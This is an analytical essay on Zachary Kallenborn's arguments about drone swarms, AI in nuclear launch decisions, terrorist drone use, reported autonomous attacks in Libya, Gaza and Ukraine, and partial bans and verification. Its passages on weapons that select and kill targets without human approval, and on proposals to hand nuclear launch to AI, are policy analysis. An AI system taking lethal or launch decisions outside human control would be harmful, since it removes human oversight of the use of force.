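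Some experts are more worried. According to Asia Times, the British electronics professor David Stupples thinks that AI and better sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, and Chinese articles claim that a detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, replied that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The most recent detailed review, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

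Kallenborn's worry is more convincing for narrow waters than for the open ocean. James Holmes, of the US Naval War College, expects navies to place underwater drones near enemy ports and in straits that submarines must pass through (Holmes, in *Will Swarms of Underwater ‘Drones’ Make Submarines Obsolete?*). Missile submarines might then need escorts to reach the deep ocean. Russia and China have more to fear from this than the United States, because their bases are close to American allies and their boats are easier to detect. They already keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, where Stefanick thinks new sensors and drones will help the defender first. Still, a government that believed its submarines were about to become detectable could react badly, even if the threat never became real.

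### AI and the decision to launch

A government that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait when it receives a warning of one. Waiting has prevented disaster before, and Kallenborn opened his 2022 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, with the best-known case. In September 1983, a Soviet computer alerted Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched an attack. The sensors showed five missiles that would detonate within perhaps 20 minutes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Petrov thought a real first strike would be much larger, he distrusted the new detection system, and radar had not confirmed the launch, so he correctly treated the warning as false. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

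Kallenborn argues that a machine programmed to retaliate at a high enough level of confidence would have started a nuclear war in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for American missiles and Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false. That is true of the machine he describes, but designers could build in Petrov's doubts, for example by requiring confirmation from radar. It is harder to prepare a machine for an error that nobody has thought of. Petrov didn't know that sunlight had caused the alarm, but he could see that the reported attack made no sense.

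The essay also warns about small error rates. If a system checked for an attack every minute and one check in a million gave a false alarm, there would be a false alarm about every two years on average. Because nuclear attacks are so rare, almost every alarm would be false. Kallenborn said in the podcast that even a very small error rate could likewise cause many mistakes in a swarm of 10,000 drones.

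Nobody could properly measure a launch system's error rate, because there is so little real data on nuclear war. The only two nuclear attacks took place in 1945, before nuclear missiles and early-warning satellites existed. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge. Engineers can train and test a system on simulated wars, but its performance then depends on whether they have correctly guessed what a real one would look like.

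In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI weapons had left leaders too little time to respond. They therefore proposed an American "dead hand" that would give AI control over nuclear launch, as Field (2019) reported in *Strangelove redux*. The name comes from a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War and which War on the Rocks describes in a later article on automated launch. Such a system removes an enemy's hope of escaping retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it. It can also make a threat more believable, because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment.

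This argument has some force even if the submarines are safe, because their crews still need someone to give the order. But a state could deal with that problem by naming successors or building tougher communications, neither of which requires a machine to judge whether an attack is real. Rautenbach's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) makes a better case for giving AI a limited role. He thinks AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, though he warns that its failures could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

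Official policy in 2026 favours human control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use them, and that section 1638 of a US defence act also supports human control. The article considers it unlikely that any government will hand the decision to a machine. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither pledge, and the Biden-Xi agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. One of Lin's (2025) five principles for AI in nuclear weapons is that such agreements are difficult to verify, and he recommends that states also set limits on themselves.

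These promises cover only the final decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats the US-China agreement as a starting point, because AI is beginning to enter early warning and the systems that advise commanders. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) covers the current modernisation of the entire US nuclear command system. A human who has minutes to approve a machine's advice may not exercise much control. Chatham House notes that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. Petrov had time to doubt his computer and knew it was new.

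### Who will get swarms

Kallenborn expects simple swarms to spread widely and complex ones to spread slowly. His Modern War Institute article notes that a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School built a swarm of fifty aircraft from commercial parts almost a decade earlier, and that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the Perdix drone. The US Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft are at the complex extreme. They will escort fighter jets, will reportedly be able to swarm, and cost an estimated $20.5 million to $27.5 million each. Few countries can build one such aircraft, let alone make many work together.

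In 2021 Kallenborn predicted that China, Russia, the United States and perhaps middling powers such as Turkey would acquire massive swarms operating across land, sea and air, but that Armenia and Azerbaijan probably would not. Armenia was on his list of states with swarm programmes by 2024. This is consistent with his prediction, because a programme may produce only a handful of small drones.

Kallenborn argues in his 2024 brief that, besides funding and engineering swarms, an army must work out where they are useful, train people to use them and keep replacing the drones it loses. Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month. Demand for swarms also varies between countries. A 2012 master's thesis found that eight drones were enough to overwhelm a naval destroyer, with four typically hitting the ship, which gives a country that fears a larger navy a strong incentive to acquire them.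 Germany did not allow its forces to use armed drones until April 2022, and a government with such doubts about armed drones will have more about swarms of them.

Kallenborn thinks states may refuse to sell a drone swarm if it could upset a regional balance of power, as some US senators tried to block drone sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2020. Export controls could slow the spread of large platforms, but the software that turns drones into a swarm fits on a thumb drive. The Missile Technology Control Regime would apply only to swarms with aircraft that can carry more than 500 kilograms, so it misses most small drones. Parts also get past controls. Western countries manufactured 40 of the 53 components that investigators identified in Iran's Shahed-136 drone, despite years of sanctions.

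Kallenborn recommends different policies for different kinds of swarms. Since small aerial swarms will spread anyway, the United States might help its allies acquire them and agree on responsible ways to use them. It should be much more cautious with swarms that could upset the balance of power, especially those that hunt submarines, and might seek multilateral controls on undersea drones that can swarm.

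Russell was less optimistic about small weapons. He compared them to Kalashnikov rifles, of which he said 75 million are in private hands, and argued that mass production would inevitably spread them beyond professional armies. Kallenborn replied that a swarm of armed ground vehicles would be much harder to spread than a swarm of quadcopters. They were mostly talking about different weapons. Kallenborn agreed that large numbers of cooperating quadcopters, the machines that matter for terrorism, were a real concern.

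### Obstacles for terrorists

Islamic State flew armed commercial drones over the battle of Mosul in 2016, and a US commander recalled seeing twelve "killer bees" overhead at one point. In *Swarming Terror* (2022), Kallenborn, Gary Ackerman (a terrorism scholar at the University at Albany) and Bleek see this as part of a trend towards attacks with several drones. More drones can do more damage and overwhelm defences built to track or catch one at a time. *Swarming Terror* even raises the possibility of "mass discriminatory terrorism", in which drones attack many chosen people while largely sparing bystanders.

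The main obstacle for terrorists is control. Kallenborn and his co-authors cite an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot's performance collapses beyond about four drones. Most terrorist cells have only a few members, so they cannot supply a pilot for every drone, and a large group that could train enough pilots would still have to coordinate them. Software could take over much of the work, but a true swarm has to combine data from many sensors and run complex algorithms. This assessment dates from 2022, and the software barrier is likely to fall sooner than the others.

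Affordable drones also usually carry a few pounds at most. A group that wants to kill many people may find an older method simpler, such as the truck bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995. The most damaging drone attack the authors describe, a 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities that stopped more than half of the country's daily output, supports their caution because a state was probably behind it. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran.

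Terrorists have failed with advanced weapons before. In the podcast, Kallenborn recalled that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had vast resources but could not make its biological weapons programme work. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was a deadly toxin and came out unharmed. Russell replied that several companies already sell autonomous weapons, whereas none makes and sells biological ones. This is the best reason to doubt that terrorists will fail with drones as Aum did with biological weapons.

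Kallenborn and colleagues want security agencies to look for early signs that a group is interested in flying several drones, and to work with manufacturers and distributors who might notice them. They also want better protection for airports, infrastructure and heads of state, at a cost that matches the risk to each target. US law made this harder because it allowed only certain federal authorities to operate counter-drone systems. Kallenborn and colleagues suggested a national network of remotely operated or autonomous defences if that rule stayed in place.

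### Existential terrorism

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They considered three routes. Terrorists could attack humanity directly, which would take extraordinary capabilities. They could also sabotage the measures that protect people from another catastrophe, or damage society so badly that it could no longer cope with one. The last two routes require much less skill, but they lead to extinction only if a separate disaster follows or is already under way.

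The authors consider success by any route extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, though possible in theory. Motive is one reason. Kallenborn told George Mason University that most terrorists probably don't want to wipe out humanity because they "have constituencies and things they want to achieve". Asked whether drones and AI would eventually destroy everyone, he said no, but called the scenario plausible enough to take seriously.

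Kallenborn recommends, at a minimum, that analysts study the possibility instead of dismissing it. Given the sabotage route, a more practical step is to guard the systems that protect against other catastrophes. Governments have good reasons to do that even if no terrorist ever tries to end the world.

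## Reported autonomous attacks in Libya, Gaza and Ukraine, and the rules he proposes

When Kallenborn proposed the WMD label in 2020, he knew of no true swarm used in combat. Since then, reports have described autonomous or swarming attacks in Libya, Gaza and Ukraine. None establishes that anyone has used an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS) in combat, though the latest report from Ukraine comes close.

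### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Rešlová reprints the passage in a teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

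The word "or" makes it unclear which attacks the Kargu-2 carried out, and the drone may have had a link even if it could attack without one. The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the report implies that soldiers probably died. The report mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to the air-defence missile systems of Haftar's forces. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took it to mean the forces themselves.

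Kallenborn was one of the first two writers to draw attention to the passage. In his essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, he answered "Quite possibly". Its main claim, quoted by Connecticut Public (2021), was that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it was probably the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon. He told The Verge that the UN report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, was more sceptical, pointing out that forces were also firing long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it.

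George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) opens by stating as fact that the drone attacked soldiers autonomously, but further down Kallenborn says "we don't know".

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, doubted that the Kargu-2 was truly autonomous. It argued in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that a drone that only locks on to a target and tracks it is closer to a heat-seeking missile. It guessed that the Kargu-2 could pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not rank objectives or apply the laws of war. It also counted the programming as a form of human control.

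This standard is much stricter than Kallenborn's, under which a weapon need only move itself and pick its own targets. A crude drone that dives at anything shaped like a person would meet his standard but not UNIDIR's, and it would be more dangerous than a drone that could apply the law. UNIDIR thought the label mattered less than the reliability of such weapons. It expected their first users to be those willing to risk using weapons that often fail, rather than the rich and cautious states that lead in the technology.

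Kallenborn worries less about older loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, because many of them home in on radar. He told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The Kargu-2's maker advertises software that recognises vehicles and people, and such software might mistake the child for a soldier.

### Gaza, 2021

In May 2021, during an 11-day conflict with Hamas, Israel reportedly used groups of small drones that communicated with each other. Gross (2021) reported in *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* that the drones located targets and directed airstrikes. Fox News relayed a New Scientist report that this might be the first combat use of a swarm.

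In Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Kallenborn wrote, this time without a "might", that Israel had used a true swarm in combat for the first time in history, though he did not think it was sophisticated. A small number of drones made by Elbit Systems apparently coordinated their searches and sent what they found to an app, which combined it with other intelligence. Mortars and ground-based missiles then took part in strikes on dozens of targets.

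Kallenborn's claim of a "first" goes beyond the evidence. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar, quoted by UAS Vision, said it was unclear whether these were the world's first swarm attacks, though it was one of the first times Israel had officially acknowledged using the technology. DefenseScoop (2026) still qualifies its account of the episode with "reportedly".

Kallenborn was more careful about whether humans controlled the swarm. Some media reports suggested that it had chosen its own victims, but he found no indication of that, and he pointed out that a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered it. It is also uncertain whether the drones were armed. His Defense One article mostly describes them searching, while *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, his Brookings essay of the same year, says they appeared to carry a mixture of sensors and weapons. On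 either account, Gaza is evidence that simple swarms have reached the battlefield, but not that an AFADS has.

### Ukraine

Most large drone attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine have not involved swarms in Kallenborn's sense. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that a crew uploads a Shahed attack drone's route before launch, and that such an attack relies on numbers. In Kallenborn's terms, these are drones en masse. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, noted that Russia and Ukraine had each built and fielded more than a million drones, partly because they lose so many. Even if most are shot down, a few may get through, and the rest use up the enemy's air defences.

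Claims about autonomous killing in Ukraine go back to at least 2023. Foreign Affairs (2024) cited the deployment of a drone from the Ukrainian company Saker as a sign that time to regulate was running out, but noted that nobody had independently verified the claim about the drone.

A more specific claim appeared on 10 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tested a group of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Someone switched the drones to a "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human approving the attacks.

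The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer whose industry would benefit from it, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without a human, and Small Wars Journal adds that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account of Ukrainian drones whose AI modules lock on to targets about a kilometre away, so the official position is weak evidence of what units at the front do. Small Wars Journal also calls this potentially the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people, which overlooks the reports from Libya five years earlier.

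If the account is accurate, the ten drones were armed, steered themselves and chose their own targets. The drones in an AFADS must also communicate with one another. Small Wars Journal calls the group a swarm but doesn't say whether the drones exchanged any information after they cut the link. If they did, the group would be the first known AFADS, though far smaller than the 1,000 drones that Kallenborn suggested as a rough minimum for a WMD. Otherwise, they were ten separate autonomous weapons attacking the same area.

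### Finding out who chose the target

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Inspectors can look for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but autonomy is mostly software and may be just one setting on a remotely operated drone. UNIDIR adds that a manufacturer's boasts about AI and a user's denials are about equally credible, and that even taking the weapon apart may not reveal what it can do.

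Kallenborn therefore wants to look for violations during and after attacks, not in factories. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he suggested using a swarm's size as a proxy for autonomy. If thousands of drones are operating together, an observer can infer that they are highly autonomous and that probably no human is choosing each target. His 2025 essay added reaction speed as another sign. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, according to his Brookings essay, while a Rheinmetall defensive system can respond to an incoming grenade in less than one millisecond.

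Neither sign shows who chose the targets. Kallenborn concedes that a large group of drones might just be following GPS routes, so he would also look for changes in their behaviour in response to events. But these changes would show only that the drones were moving autonomously, because a commander could have approved every target before launch. The size of the group is also no help in judging small attacks, and the suspected cases in Libya and at Chasiv Yar were both small as far as anyone knows.

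Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video from fallen drones, and can trace components to their makers. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomous operation if a drone seems unable to receive commands, and strong evidence against it if the drone lacks a specialised AI chip. The chip test works only for weapons that rely on machine learning, because a munition that homes in on radar can select a target without such a chip. A working radio receiver proves little, since the operator may have switched the drone to autonomous mode.

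He accepts that sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that forensics is no "panacea". He would supplement it with intercepted orders, official policies and evidence of how an army trains. Small Wars Journal takes a more pessimistic view, warning that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds.

In the podcast, Kallenborn compared this approach to the response to chemical attacks in Syria, where other governments reacted to the use of sarin and not to the factories that made it. Violations of his proposed rules would be harder to prove, however. Any use of sarin is illegal, so traces of it are enough to show a violation. A soldier killed by a drone may have died in a lawful attack, and the wreckage may look the same whether or not the attack was lawful. Kallenborn doubts that punishment would matter much between major powers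 already at war. He expects it to work better in smaller conflicts, if only by naming and shaming whoever was responsible.

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposes requiring states to prove that a human controlled each attack by an uncrewed weapon. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a system that he and Mark Gubrud first outlined in 2013. For every attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The weapon would keep its own record. Software would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered a single bit of the record. The state would keep the recordings and give an international body only the hashes. Months later, that body could request the recordings of a particular attack and check them against the hashes.

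Altmann's grounds for such a request include suspiciously fast reactions and more sub-swarms than a realistic number of operators could control. This is a better use for Kallenborn's indicators, because they need only raise a suspicion, which the records can then confirm or rule out. But the system depends on the cooperation of the states it is meant to check, and Altmann calls political will the main problem. Jamming is another difficulty, because a drone that destroys itself in an attack would have to send its record to the control station beforehand, which it can't do if the enemy has cut its link. A state that cheated could also blame every missing record on jamming.

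Stuart Russell, Kallenborn's fellow guest on the podcast, wanted to build the limit into the hardware. A weapon's onboard computer would have no physical connection to its firing circuit, so only a remote signal could fire it, and states would have to keep a fixed ratio of weapons to human control stations. Russell admitted that a state could get around the first rule by replacing the human operator with a computer. That rule would also ban weapons that can still fire when their signals are jammed, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous.

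### A partial ban

Kallenborn told George Mason University that he did not support a broad ban on autonomous weapons because they are complex to define. His Brookings essay illustrates the difficulty with landmines, which operate without human control, and with the guns and missiles that protect ships and cities from incoming fire, which do so to varying degrees. He proposes that governments start with weapons that pose a high risk to civilians and have little military value. They could sort autonomous weapons into tiers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. A weapon's tier would depend on how likely an error is and how much it would harm civilians.

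| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What it would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kallenborn | Autonomous CBRN weapons; possibly also anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning, including swarms | Low-risk weapons, such as turrets that defend ships against missiles |
| Russell's fallback | Small autonomous weapons, below a payload limit of perhaps 5 or 20 kg | Larger systems, such as autonomous tanks and submarines |
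| ICRC | Autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people | Others, with limits on targets, time, area and scale, and with human supervision |
| Altmann | All autonomous weapons except close-in defences | Weapons that a human controls remotely |

His other model is the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines but not anti-vehicle ones. A similar treaty might cover only machine-learning weapons aimed at people, since software struggles to tell a farmer from a soldier. Kallenborn thinks military powers would accept this more readily than a total ban because they could keep the weapons they are afraid to give up. In Defense One, he added that great powers might welcome limits on anti-personnel swarms if the swarms threatened them more than helped them.

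The Ottawa Convention is an odd model for winning over great powers, because the United States, Russia and China had all stayed out of it, as Kallenborn himself noted in a 2020 study. The claim that anti-personnel swarms have little military value is also doubtful. Kallenborn rated swarms highly against infantry in the same study, and if the report from Chasiv Yar is true, an army under pressure thought such weapons worth testing. The line between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle weapons would also be harder to check for drones than for mines. An anti-vehicle mine physically requires heavy pressure to set it off, but the Kargu-2's maker says that the same drone can attack both vehicles and people.

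*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight and payload. Russell's fallback proposal does this, and he cited a nineteenth-century St Petersburg agreement that banned explosive projectiles below about 400 grams, which ruled out exploding bullets but not artillery. A payload limit would also target the cheap weapons most likely to spread. However, an inspector who weighs a drone still has to find out whether it is autonomous. Altmann points out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

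Supporters of a broader ban argue that letting a machine decide to kill is dangerous whatever the size of the weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) agreed that unregulated development could lead to a destabilising arms race, and warned that uncertainty over who is responsible for what a weapon does could turn a small incident into an international crisis. Altmann adds that once one important state deploys such weapons, others may rush to deploy systems that are likely to break the laws of war.

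The ICRC's position, in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, is closer to Kallenborn's than to a total ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and any that target people, whether or not they use machine learning. It would regulate the rest. Kallenborn's Brookings essay describes the ICRC as focusing on "unpredictable" weapons and omits its ban on weapons that target people, the prohibition most like his own. The ICRC's version is simpler to apply because nobody has to establish what kind of software chose the victim. Project Ploughshares' *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* draws on Kallenborn for a risk-based approach but goes further, placing all weapons without meaningful human control in the category that requires specific prohibitions.

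Major military powers have argued that existing law is enough. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a ban would be ineffective, leave law-abiding countries less able to defend themselves against those that ignored it, and even be inhumane. In a 2013 report excerpted by Rešlová, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns set out the humanitarian reasoning, which holds that machines should be compared with human soldiers, who often do badly, and that armies might even have a duty to use machines that obeyed the law better.

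Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether by people or machines. But it gives outsiders no way to find out whether a human chose the target, and it does little to keep small autonomous weapons from terrorists. Kallenborn wants export controls to help keep these weapons from terrorists, whether or not governments agree on a ban. He also wants states to share defences against swarms with allies that cannot develop their own.

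### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Kallenborn judged in 2021 that the meetings had "accomplished little" towards a treaty, though they had clarified what states wanted and drawn attention to the risks. Altmann blames the CCW's consensus rule. By his count in 2024, more than 100 states wanted a binding agreement, but the ten that opposed it were enough to stop negotiations from starting. The talks had produced only a set of voluntary guidelines, in 2019.

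In the podcast, Kallenborn said that bans have usually come after armies have used a weapon widely, and that only fear could bring one sooner. Russell answered that states had banned biological weapons before anyone released the worst of them. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes part of the deadlock to how people talk about the issue. If anything short of a ban counts as failure, states may overlook points they already agree on. Kallenborn's tiers would give them something to negotiate over besides a total ban.

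On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. This is more than the talks had achieved when Kallenborn assessed them, but governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Three months earlier, Small Wars Journal had named the United States, China and Russia as the main opponents of binding rules, which might reduce their flexibility and military advantage. Kallenborn's case for a partial ban depends on great powers objecting mainly to how many weapons a treaty would cover. If they object to being bound at all, a narrower treaty will not persuade them to join.
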